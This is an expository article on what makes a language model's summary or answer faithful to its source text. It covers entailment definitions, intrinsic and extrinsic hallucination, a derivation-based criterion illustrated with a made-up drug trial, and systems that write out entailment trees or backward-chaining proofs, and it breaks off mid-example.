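# Faithfulness as derivability: when a model's output can be reasoned back to its source text

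## What it means for an output to be faithful to a source

In the study of software that writes text, an output is faithful if everything it asserts follows from the text the system was given to work from. Most current research on faithfulness concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word, and can then write fluently on almost any subject.

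The two tasks that matter most here are summarisation and question answering from a supplied text. In summarisation, a model must shorten a document while keeping the important content. In question answering, it must answer a question from one or more supplied passages. The user may supply these passages, for example by pasting in a contract, or a search program may fetch web pages or company files and add them to the model's input. Engineers call the second arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. In both tasks, the supplied text is the source, and each statement in the output that a reader could check by itself is a claim.

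*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) places summarisation among the tasks whose input contains everything the output needs. A summariser has more material than it can use and only has to select from it, so it never needs facts from elsewhere, whereas a program that continues a story from its opening line has to invent. Question answering from a supplied text is similar to summarisation, except that the source may not contain the answer, in which case the faithful response is to decline to answer.

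### Supported, contradicted, or neither

Entailment is the older name for the relation between a source and a claim that follows from it. In strict logic, a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which the text is true. People who build language software usually use a looser definition. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition at the US standards institute, gives the one that had become standard: a text entails a claim if someone reading the text would typically infer that the claim is most likely true. The reader may draw on background knowledge, as long as that knowledge doesn't establish the claim without the text.

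Annotators who judge a claim against a source text commonly choose among three labels. Under the instructions in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), "entailment" means that the claim is definitely true given the text, "contradiction" means that it is definitely false, and "neutral" means that the text does not settle the matter.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that shows both ways a claim can be unfaithful to its source. According to the source text, US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have started. One summary gives 2021 as the year the Ebola vaccine was approved, which the source contradicts. Another includes the claim that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. This may well be true,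 but the source doesn't mention China, so a reader who has only the source cannot tell.

Researchers call the date an intrinsic error and the Chinese trials an extrinsic one. They also call both "hallucinations", and a hallucination rate is the share of outputs or claims that a given test marks as unsupported. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), who sorted errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses material that is in the document, and an extrinsic error brings in material that is not. Ji and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, by how the claim relates to the source. For them, intrinsic errors contradict the source, and extrinsic errors are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

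The two definitions mostly agree, because a model that scrambles the facts in its source tends to contradict them, but they can differ. One of the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested summarised an article about the London mayoral race and called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They count the error as intrinsic because every word has a basis in the article. But the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Khan had held the office, so the error is extrinsic under the later definition from Ji and colleagues. That definition has become the usual one, and "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have that meaning below.

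*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data, and widens "intrinsic" to include claims the input doesn't support as well as claims it contradicts. Under that scheme, the sentence about Chinese trials could count as intrinsic if it appeared in a summary. Two papers can therefore report intrinsic error rates for the same model but count different things, so readers of recent papers should check which definition each one uses.

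### Faithful and true

Faithfulness does not depend on whether the source is right. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li et al., 2024), a collection of machine-written summaries with human annotations, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. The claim "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful to that passage. A summary that repeats the passage's mistake is still faithful, even though it is false.

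The same thing happens in question answering. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town, and a user who asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but fails the task, because the user asked what the document says. The competition guidelines from NIST account for the error in both cases, since the model's claim rests on background knowledge alone.

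An extrinsic error can also be true. In the London example, one system dated the election to 2016, which is correct, but the article never gives the year.

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word, hallucination, for both untrue and unfaithful output. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, split the term into factuality hallucination, which conflicts with the real world or has no basis in it, and faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's input or from the output's own logic. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every test of hallucination assumes a "reference world" that settles what is true and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. For a summary, the reference world is the source document, which outside knowledge may not override. For a trivia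 question with no document, it is the real world. In their example, a model has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarisation would probably mark this reply as an error, while those who study trivia questions probably would not.

Maynez and colleagues held that a summariser may depart from strict faithfulness by drawing on background knowledge, if the result is a better summary that is factual with respect to both the document and that knowledge. They pointed out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues note that most of the literature is warier of such additions, because nobody can verify an extrinsic claim from the source.

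Early evidence supported wariness about information a model adds to its source. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search, over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false. The models dated from 2020 or earlier and had far less factual knowledge than current ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model's additions are true. A better argument is that people supply a document because they want to know what is in it, and often because it is private or newer than the model. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) points out that a document may update or correct what a model has learned. A model that overrides the source whenever the two disagree will sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes reintroduce outdated information, and the user cannot tell which.

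"Faithfulness" also has a separate meaning in AI research. Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and researchers call the trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to plant a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and see whether a model that changes its answer to match the hint mentions the hint in its trace. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, distinguish this "reasoning faithfulness" from "input faithfulness" and observe that many researchers confuse them. The two are independent, so every claim in a summary could follow from the document even if the trace misdescribes how the model produced it. Below, "faithful" always means faithful to a source.

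### Why fluent models add and distort

A model can write fluently about an article without being faithful to it, because the classic training method mainly rewards fluency. Maynez and colleagues explain that summarisation systems learned by maximising the probability, word by word, of a human-written reference summary. A plausible word in the right position earns credit whether or not the document supports it.

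Models can learn to add unsupported content from the reference summaries they are trained on. XSum, the dataset Maynez and colleagues used, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions journalists wrote for them. Journalists put facts in these introductions that the rest of the article does not repeat. In a sample of 500 articles, annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the human-written introductions and in 73% to 79% of the summaries from the four systems tested. A system that imitated the introductions perfectly would have added unsupported content about as often as these systems did.

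Li and colleagues compile later annotations that show a similar pattern. PEGASUS, a strong summariser of the time, produced unfaithful summaries for 60.7% of XSum articles but only 13.3% of articles in CNN/DM, another news dataset whose reference summaries keep closer to the text. The datasets also differ in other ways (XSum summaries are single, highly compressed sentences), so reference quality may not explain the whole gap.

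Bad references do not fully explain the errors that Maynez and colleagues found. Only 7.4% of the human-written sentences contained an intrinsic error, compared with 17% to 20% for the systems. Maynez and colleagues attribute the systems' intrinsic errors to weak understanding of the document as a whole. The systems produced the right names and offices but matched them incorrectly.

These percentages describe older models. Current models learn from far more text and then go through further training to follow instructions. But Huang and colleagues observe that the first and largest stage of training still optimises for completing text rather than for doing what a user asks. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as a persistent problem even in frontier models.

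Large models also make errors because of how much they already know, a problem that small summarisers had in a milder form. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites two mechanisms by which this knowledge displaces the source. Attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier text, may lose information from the passage, and feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, may overwrite it. How often this happens depends on the set-up, and it is rare when the model has a single source and nothing prompts it to recall a competing fact. Under those conditions, four of the five models in the same paper followed the source at least 94% of the time, even on facts they held with high certainty. *MemoReason* (2026) finds a hint that when the document lacks the answer, models answer anyway more often if the subject is real and familiar than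 if it is fictitious, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The position of information in the source and the tone of the output also affect faithfulness. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) reports that models use less and less of a supplied text towards its end, even where the later part is relevant. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes a subtler distortion to alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour to its developers' wishes. For example, the output may say that a study "claims" a result when the source says the study "confirmed" it. The output may also keep a fact but add an evaluative word that the source does not contain.

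### Tracing a claim back

All of these failures break one informal rule. An output is faithful to a source if a reader can reach every claim in the output from statements in the source through a chain of valid reasoning steps, called a derivation. Some derivations are trivial because the claim restates a sentence of the source. Others require more reasoning, and Maynez and colleagues explicitly said that paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document are not hallucinations.

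A made-up news story from Liu and colleagues illustrates this rule. A company, TechCorp, reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and its chief executive attributes the shortfall to supply chain disruptions. A summary stating that revenue fell $200 million short would be faithful even though that number isn't in the story, because a reader can get it by subtraction. The model's summary is unfaithful because it states that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised the company's strong performance.

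Each claim in the summary can be checked against the story. The revenue figure appears there. The claim "exceeded expectations" contradicts the story, which says they were missed. Liu and colleagues mark the praise as false too, because the chief executive was explaining a shortfall. An executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company, so the praise might be an extrinsic error rather than an intrinsic one. Either way, it can't be derived from the story, and that is enough to make the summary unfaithful.

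The derivation rule is stricter than the definition Liu and colleagues adopt, because a claim whose status is unknown fails it. They count an output as hallucinated only if at least one claim is false in the reference world, so a claim whose status is unknown does not count by itself.

The natural way to apply the rule is to work backwards from the output. Working forwards from the source would produce an endless list of claims, because the TechCorp story also entails that revenue was below $3 billion, below $4 billion, and so on. The output contains only a handful of claims, and each one narrows down which sentences of the source could matter. The definitions already start from the output. For Maynez and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, one unsupported stretch of the output makes the whole unfaithful. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) sets out a formal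 test of whether an identified source supports a system's statement, and it also starts from a single self-contained statement in the output.

A good summary needs more than faithfulness, because the backward check does not catch omissions. A summary of the TechCorp story that left out the missed forecast could pass on every claim and still mislead. Maynez and colleagues point out that the first sentence of any document follows from the document, so a system could score perfectly by copying that sentence.

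The check also depends on how the checker splits the output into claims. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. Even with that precaution, the check may miss a change from "confirmed" to "claims", because a study that confirmed a result presumably also claimed it. The outcome depends, too, on which inference steps count as valid, and definitions of entailment disagree about this. A definition that requires a conclusion to be "definitely true" allows fewer steps than one that requires it to be "most likely true".

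## The criterion and which inferences it allows

An exact version of the derivation rule has to name two things that the informal version leaves open: which background knowledge a derivation may use, and which reasoning steps it may take. Call the source S, the permitted background knowledge B and the permitted rules of inference R. An output is faithful to S, relative to B and R, if every claim in it has a derivation. A derivation is a finite list of statements that ends in the claim, and each statement in the list comes from S, comes from B, or follows from earlier statements by a rule in R. In symbols, every claim c in the output must satisfy

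S ∪ B ⊢_R c

where S ∪ B means the source and the background knowledge taken together, and ⊢_R means "leads, by the rules in R, to".

The derivation must also require at least one statement from S. Otherwise a model could fill a summary with common knowledge. NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009), written for an earlier round of the textual entailment competition, give the example of a text that says a space capsule was recovered on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing. Judges had to mark the claim that people first reached the moon in 1969 as "unknown", even if they knew it was true, because the text gives no year for the recovery or the landing.

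NIST's 2011 guidelines, described earlier, set a stricter condition on background knowledge. Taken literally, it would fail a summary for repeating a source sentence that is common knowledge. Applying the condition to the derivation, as above, makes more sense because a claim copied from the source then always passes.

### Six claims about a drug trial

Suppose a model has to summarise this made-up report:

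> The trial enrolled 240 people in Leeds and Hull. Of these, 150 received the drug and the rest received a placebo. Within a week, 30 people on the drug and 27 on the placebo had recovered.

The summary makes six claims, and a checker works backwards from each to the report. The checker can read directly in the report that 150 people got the drug, and can work out that 90 people got the placebo by subtracting 150 from 240.

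The summary also states that recovery within a week was more common on the placebo. To confirm this, the checker needs to compare recovery rates, because the raw counts alone (30 on the drug and 27 on the placebo) would give the opposite result. The report gives both counts and the size of the drug group, 150, and the subtraction gives the size of the placebo group, 90. So 30 of 150 people recovered on the drug, which is 20%, and 27 of 90 on the placebo, which is 30%.

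The claim that the trial was in England needs a fact from outside the report, namely that Leeds and Hull are English cities. (The condition about using the source has an odd-looking effect here. "The trial was in England" can pass, but "Leeds is in England" cannot, because the report contributes nothing to it.)

The other two claims can't be derived from the report. "All 240 people were in Leeds" contradicts its opening sentence. "The drug slowed recovery" is a causal claim, but the report gives only a difference between two groups. It doesn't mention random assignment, so the people on the drug may have been sicker from the start. Also, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the drug did nothing.

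| Claim | Derivation | Stated facts only | With deduction | With common knowledge too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people got the drug | Stated | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 90 people got the placebo | 240 − 150 = 90 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Recovery was commoner on the placebo | 27/90 = 30%, 30/150 = 20% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The trial was in England | Leeds and Hull are in England | Fail | Fail | Pass |
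| All 240 people were in Leeds | None | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The drug slowed recovery | None | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Score | | 1/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |

The summary is unfaithful under all three standards, since a single failed claim is enough. But many tests report the share of claims that fail, which depends on the standard. A test that accepts only stated facts, as some do by forbidding inference in their prompts, would give this summary a hallucination rate of 83%. A test that also allows deduction and common knowledge would give it 33%. A published rate therefore means little unless the researchers say what they used for B and R.

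The two claims fail in different ways. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish groundedness (whether a step reports the given material correctly) from validity (whether it follows from earlier steps). Their example is a model that puts Einstein's death in 1965. If the source gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If the model's earlier steps instead put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, the statement is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955. The claim about Leeds is ungrounded, while the claim about slowed recovery starts from correct figures but draws an invalid conclusion.

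The score also depends on how the checker splits the summary. "All 240 people were in Leeds" could count as two claims, that 240 people took part and that all of them were in Leeds. The number is in the report, so under the most generous standard the score rises from 4/6 to 5/7. The six claims could also be written as three sentences. The first gives the group sizes and the country, the second puts everyone in Leeds, and the third says that recovery was more common on the placebo because the drug slowed it. A checker who marks whole sentences would pass only the first, for a score of 1/3. If the checker can't use common knowledge, that sentence fails too and the score is zero.

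In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, a study of automatic scoring at the travel company Expedia, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) concede that the number of facts in a text is subjective and that the boundaries between them can be fuzzy. They split outputs that they took to be faithful into 1,393 single sentences and had GPT-4 rate each one. It rated 6.8% of them "highly unfaithful", mainly because a sentence by itself was incomplete. One sentence recorded that a customer had asked for no further assistance, and GPT-4's criticism was that this did not capture the essence of the conversation. Such an omission does not affect whether the sentence follows from the source.

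### What a typical reader would infer

In language software, a text usually counts as entailing a statement if a reader would typically infer from the text that the statement is most likely true. This definition leaves B and R to the judgement of ordinary readers. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini wrote the original version for the first textual entailment competition and published it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, the European research network behind the competition. They warned that the definition was "not mature yet".

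The inference doesn't have to be certain. One test item describes a shootout in May 1993 "that killed" a Mexican cardinal, and the claim is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could in theory have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the claim as entailed. PASCAL's annotators were also told to avoid cases where an inference was possible but not clearly very likely. The competition therefore provided little evidence about these intermediate cases, where disputes about faithfulness tend to arise.

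Under NIST's later guidelines, from 2009, "John purchased the book" entails that John paid for it, but "Mary criticized the proposal" doesn't entail that Mary rejected it. Both judgments seem right. The guidelines also allow the inference that European cars sell in Russia from a text that describes a new Russian middle class as craving them. This inference is weaker, since people can crave cars that aren't sold where they live.

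Some of the competition's rules would be wrong for checking summaries. Under the 2009 rules, judges had to ignore the difference between past and present tense, so a text announcing that Yahoo "is buying" Overture entailed that Yahoo bought it. This was convenient because the competition's texts and claims could come from different dates. But in a summary of business news, reporting an announced deal as a completed one is a serious error. By 2011, NIST had replaced this rule and instructed annotators to interpret tenses by each document's publication date.

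Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, recount a more basic dispute. In 2005 the linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that the definition had to be more precise. They wanted it to limit how much world knowledge could enter an inference and to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without asserting it. For instance, "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but it would still be true if they all had survived.

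Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied in 2006 that nobody should prescribe which inferences are legitimate. He argued that annotation tasks should feel natural to untrained people, and that language software should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. Both sides preferred to call the relation "inference" because it had moved so far from what logicians mean by entailment.

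The field never formally settled the matter, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that it has clearly moved towards Manning's position, with large datasets that prioritise natural judgements over rigorous guidelines. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) still describes the original purpose in Manning's terms, as modelling what a "reasonable, attentive, and informed" person would plausibly infer.

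For checking faithfulness, the explicit limits that Zaenen and colleagues asked for look more useful than Manning's appeal to what people would infer. Someone who relies on a summary of a contract needs to know what the contract supports, and two people checking the summary ought to reach the same verdict. Manning's approach can't guarantee that, because people often disagree about what to infer. His argument is a good one if the aim is software that understands language as people do.

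Implicature still has to count, because readers will act on what a summary suggests. If the summary of the trial says "30 people recovered within a week", this follows logically from the source, in which 57 people recovered, but a reader would take 30 to be the total. NIST's 2009 rules sensibly treat a similar case as a contradiction, where the text reports 30 deaths in a train accident and the claim is that 27 people died. Strict logic can therefore be more lenient than ordinary reading. A workable compromise is to interpret both the source and the output as an ordinary reader would, and then apply explicit rules to those meanings.

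Read literally, the definition also has technical faults. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) test a series of definitions against counterexamples. One problem is that readers don't draw most of the conclusions a text supports. A text that says Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath supports the claim that he has no extreme fear of bathing, but hardly anyone reading it would think of that. Likewise, few people reading about the drug trial would work out that 90 people got the placebo. Korman and colleagues therefore ask what a reader would be justified in inferring, whether or not the reader actually infers it.

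Another problem is that a conclusion can be highly probable without being entailed. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, a reader can justifiably conclude that he most probably lost. The text still doesn't entail that he lost, because somebody wins and nothing in the text rules out John. Korman and colleagues remove "most likely" from the definition for this reason. The raffle also helps to explain the verdict on the cardinal. His death in 1993 is far less certain than John's loss, but the text about the shootout conveys that he died then, while the text about the raffle conveys nothing about who won. Entailment seems to require that the text communicate the conclusion, however probable the conclusion is.

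Their final definition is relative to a group of readers. A text entails a claim for a group if a typical member would be justified in inferring the claim from the text. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that both names refer to the same compound, but not for the general public. Choosing the group amounts to choosing B, which gives a principled way to decide whether a summary can say that the trial was in England. The claim passes in a summary for British doctors. In a summary for readers who have never heard of Hull, the model should either omit the claim or supply the missing fact from a source the reader can check. It is also safer to restrict B to stable facts, such as the location of a city, and exclude facts that change, such as who runs a country.

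### The "according to the source" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google, bases its criterion on ordinary usage instead of inference. A model's statement meets the criterion if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, ...", completed with that statement. Human annotators first decide whether they can tell what the statement means in its context, and only then compare it with the source. Rashkin and colleagues call a statement that passes "attributable to identified sources". They tried the method on two sets of conversational question answering, one set of summaries and one set of sentences generated from tables.

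The phrase "according to the report" makes the truth of the source irrelevant and excludes statements that rest on background knowledge alone. "According to the report, Leeds is in England" is therefore wrong for the drug trial. Most people would also object to "according to the report, the drug slowed recovery".

The "according to" test is less helpful with deductions. The report contains every number needed to compare the recovery rates, but not the comparison itself. One annotator might accept "according to the report, recovery was more common on the placebo", and another might object that the comparison is the summariser's own. The test doesn't settle B or R, because people apply whatever standard the phrase "according to" brings to mind.

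### Too weak or too strong

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) uses logic to analyze hallucination. The simplest case is a program that receives a few facts and must express all of them, for example that a place is a restaurant, serves Italian food and has low prices. In an earlier analysis by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, the program has hallucinated if its output doesn't follow from the input, and has omitted something if the input doesn't follow from the output. Van Deemter combines these two tests with the distinction between claims the input contradicts and claims it merely doesn't support.

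| Output | Does it follow from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| An Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Too weak |
| An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Too strong |
| A vegetarian restaurant | No | No | Independent of the input |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Contradicts the input |

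A summary only has to follow from its source. Van Deemter points out that requiring the source to follow from the summary makes no sense without major changes, because a summary should contain only the most important content. So "an Italian restaurant" is faithful as a summary, and the three outputs below it in the table are not.

Van Deemter criticises the definition of extrinsic error in Ji and colleagues' survey for grouping "an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" with "a vegetarian restaurant". The criticism matters less if the checker checks each claim separately, because both outputs fail on the same claim, that the food is vegetarian, and differ only in what they leave out.

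Even this scheme relies on background knowledge. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if we assume that a restaurant has a single cuisine. Ordinary language adds further difficulties, and van Deemter lists several. It is unclear, for example, whether "it's a warm day" follows from an input temperature above 22 °C. A checker that reads literally might mark "wall-to-wall sunshine" as a hallucination because the weather data don't mention walls. Van Deemter replies that the checker must account for metaphor and implicature before deciding what follows from what.

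In a pilot study, experts applied the scheme to commercial advertisements. Some advertisements contained information that was absent from the input but that a reader could infer from it with high probability. Van Deemter leaves open whether these additions are hallucinations. Under the formal criterion, whether they are faithful depends on whether R includes plausible inference or allows only deduction.

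The pilot's annotators were also encouraged to overlook phrases such as "an amazing atmosphere", because a customer could hardly prove them false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that this is a judgement about truth in the real world. Such a phrase may still not be derivable from the source.

### Contradictory sources, selective outputs and long chains

Sources sometimes contradict themselves, and in classical logic any claim follows from a contradiction. Suppose the trial report, which says that 150 people got the drug, also said that exactly 140 did. The first statement implies that either 150 people got the drug or Paris is in Spain. The second rules out 150, so Paris is in Spain. The same steps work for any claim, so every possible summary of the report would count as faithful.

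One reply is to use a paraconsistent logic, which philosophers designed so that a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Van Deemter mentions such logics in connection with chatbots that answer without a document. If the input to such a chatbot is all the data that shaped its answer, the input will tend to be inconsistent. But van Deemter adds that a paraconsistent logic would considerably complicate the idea of an output "following from" its input.

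Korman and colleagues can handle contradictory texts sensibly without new logic, because no reader would be justified in inferring an unrelated claim, such as one about cheese, from a contradictory trial report. They also consider a witness who testifies that he was at a friend's house at 7:30 pm and later testifies that he was at the gym at that time. They hold that the testimony still entails the claim about the friend's house, because inferring something from a text doesn't require believing it.

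A rule with much the same effect would allow a derivation to use only statements that are consistent with one another. "150 people got the drug" and "140 people got the drug" would then each have a derivation, but no claim about the moon would. However, a summary could still say that 150 people got the drug and, by subtracting 140 from 240, that 100 got the placebo. Each claim has a derivation from consistent statements, yet together they describe 250 people in a trial of 240. To prevent this, all the claims in an output must draw on the same consistent set of statements. Better still, the model can write that the report gives both 150 and 140. Handling such conflicts matters particularly in retrieval-augmented generation, where the source may be several web pages by people who disagree.

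In ordinary reading, unlike in classical logic, adding a sentence to a text can remove a conclusion. Korman and colleagues quote an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*: "And the tree was happy. But not really." The second sentence corrects the first, so the contradiction is only apparent. A checker that compares the claim "the tree was happy" with only the first sentence will wrongly pass it. S therefore has to be the whole source, even when a single sentence seems to be enough.

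The backward check does not catch omissions. Even an empty output passes, because it has no claims that could fail. A separate coverage score catches empty outputs but works less well for selective ones. For example, an output might say "Thirty people on the drug recovered within a week", which is in the trial report almost word for word. By itself, this suggests that the drug works, though people on the placebo did better.

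Van Deemter calls this a half truth, a term borrowed from a logical study of lying by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues. A half truth is a true statement from which the audience will infer something false. Their example is a man who boasts of his permanent position without mentioning that his employer is almost bankrupt. Silence can mislead in a similar way, as when a weather forecast leaves out a hurricane and listeners conclude that none is coming.

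The criterion can handle half truths if the checker adds to the list of claims whatever the output would lead a reader to believe. "The drug works" then goes on the list and fails because it can't be derived from the report. But the list now depends on guesses about readers, and van Deemter expects annotators to disagree substantially when applying such categories. A cautious checker could add only the suggestions that nearly any reader would pick up.

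Plausible inference is the hardest case, because small doubts accumulate. A trial in Leeds and Hull probably recruited its patients through hospitals, and those hospitals probably belonged to the National Health Service. A health service ethics committee probably reviewed the trial, probably approved it, and probably published its decision. Each step seems reasonable, but the summary ends up referring to a public document that nothing in the source suggests. If the five steps are independent and each is 90% likely, all five are true with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With seven such steps, it is more likely than not that at least one is false.

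The figure depends on whether the steps fail independently. If all five steps depend on the same assumption, they might all hold or all fail together, and the chain would be 90% likely to hold. In the worst case, no two steps fail together, and the chain holds only half the time. None of these numbers is the probability that the final claim is true, since it can be true for reasons unrelated to the chain, though the reader of a summary has no access to those reasons.

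A standard that requires only that each step be "very probable" would pass the whole chain. One remedy is to apply the threshold to the chain as a whole. For five independent steps to be 90% likely overall, each would have to be about 98% likely. A simpler remedy is to allow at most one plausible step in any derivation and require the rest to be deductive.

Korman and colleagues go further and argue that entailment can fail over a long chain of inferences even when every step is certain. They imagine someone who asks a search engine whether a theorem is true and gets back only the axioms from which mathematicians can prove it. That person still doesn't have an answer. This is a fair point about what makes a search result useful, but it applies less to summaries. A long calculation in a summary is as reliable as a short one if every step is correct, and the reader's difficulty is confirming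 that every step is.

The number of steps in an inference also depends partly on convention. Lee and Hockenmaier describe one project whose annotators required a separate step for the fact that a part of something is present in that thing, and another whose annotators did not. Adding a trivial step like this doesn't change the probability, because the step is certain. A checker needs to find the steps that are only plausible, and a finished summary seldom shows where they are.

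## Systems that write out the derivation

A summary contains claims but not the derivations behind them, so a checker has to reconstruct each derivation. Some systems write the derivation out, which lets a person or a program inspect every step between source and output. The earliest, from 2021 and 2022, ran on models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Later systems reuse several of their ideas.

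### Entailment trees

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 derivations for grade-school science questions. Each derivation is a tree whose leaves are sentences from a store of science facts and general knowledge. Two or more of these sentences together entail an intermediate conclusion, which is then combined with other sentences. The last step entails the question and its answer, rewritten as one statement. Three annotators wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each. They used the loose standard of entailment, which depends on what a typical reader would infer.

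Dalvi and colleagues then trained a model, EntailmentWriter, to produce such trees as text. Its input is a list of numbered sentences and the statement to explain. One of its trees looks like this:

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight
sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

Sentences 2 and 5 together entail a new sentence, which together with sentence 4 entails the final statement ("hypot", for hypothesis). A reader can check each step separately.

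When the input contained exactly the right sentences, 35.3% of the model's trees completely matched the annotators'. The figure fell to 25.6% when the input also contained irrelevant sentences, and to 2.9% when the system had to search the whole store. The automatic comparison was too strict, because the same sentences can often combine in more than one valid order. The researchers rated 50 trees from the easiest task by hand and judged 58% correct.

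Many of the errors were in the derivation rather than in the facts. Of the faulty steps that Dalvi and colleagues examined, 47% relied on something in the input that the step did not cite. Such a step's conclusion may well follow from the source, even though the written derivation fails.

EntailmentWriter also receives the answer in advance, so it explains answers rather than finding them. Even with the answer, it sometimes failed. When asked to explain why a person can't see someone in a dark room, the model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the one inside.

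*METGEN* (2022) replaced the single pass with a search that builds the tree one step at a time and keeps the most promising partial trees.

### Selecting statements, then inferring from them

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) divides each reasoning step between two models. A selection model picks statements from the source, and an inference model draws a conclusion from them. In later steps, the selection model can pick from these conclusions as well as the source statements.

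In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. From these, the inference model outputs the conclusion that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. In the next cycle, the selection model pairs this conclusion with the statement that congestion usually decreases as pathways increase. The inference model then outputs the conclusion that more runways usually mean less congestion, which matches one of the four answer options.

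Two restrictions keep the derivation faithful. The selection model can output only sentence labels, such as "sent 3", and ordinary code then copies in the sentences, so the model cannot invent a source statement. The inference model receives the selected statements but not the question, so it cannot present a guess at the answer as a conclusion. A third model decides after each cycle whether the latest conclusion answers the question. If no conclusion does within a set number of cycles, the system returns "Unknown".

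Creswell and Shanahan call a trace connected if every selected statement comes from the source or from an earlier inference, and valid if every inference also follows from the statements selected for it. Their design guarantees that a trace is connected but only encourages validity. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may produce nonsense.

They compared the restricted system with an unrestricted model of the same size that wrote the whole proof in one go, using the same stopping rule and a similar search. On EntailmentBank questions with irrelevant sentences in the source, the unrestricted model was slightly more accurate (76.2% against 72.9%), but it made up facts in 40% of problems, while the restricted system made up none.

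Another test removed the facts from a set of logic puzzles and left only the rules, which made a valid derivation impossible. The restricted system's accuracy fell by 48.8 percentage points, mostly because it began to answer "Unknown". A model trained to write a proof followed by an answer lost only 4.3 points, which indicates that it had been getting its answers largely without using the facts its proofs cited.

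### Working backwards from the claim

Selection and inference work forwards from the source, whereas *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses backward chaining, an old technique from automated reasoning that starts with the claim and looks for statements that would prove it. A language model handles four small jobs: checking the claim against the facts, finding a rule whose conclusion matches the claim, listing what that rule requires, and checking whether the rule confirms or denies the claim. Each requirement then becomes a new claim to prove in the same way, up to a fixed depth.

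Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) give a short example in their paper on *VeriCoT*, a later system. The source contains the rule that any child younger than 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits, and the facts that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The claim is that Charlie qualifies in 2023.

1. Look for the claim among the facts. Neither fact states it.
2. Look for a rule that ends in "qualifies for benefits". The source has one, and it sets two new goals: Charlie is under 21 in 2023, and Charlie lives with a parent.
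3. Take the first goal. No fact gives Charlie's age, but background knowledge supplies a rule: a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.
4. That rule needs a birth year. The source gives 2005, and 2023 − 2005 = 18, which is under 21. The first goal is proved.
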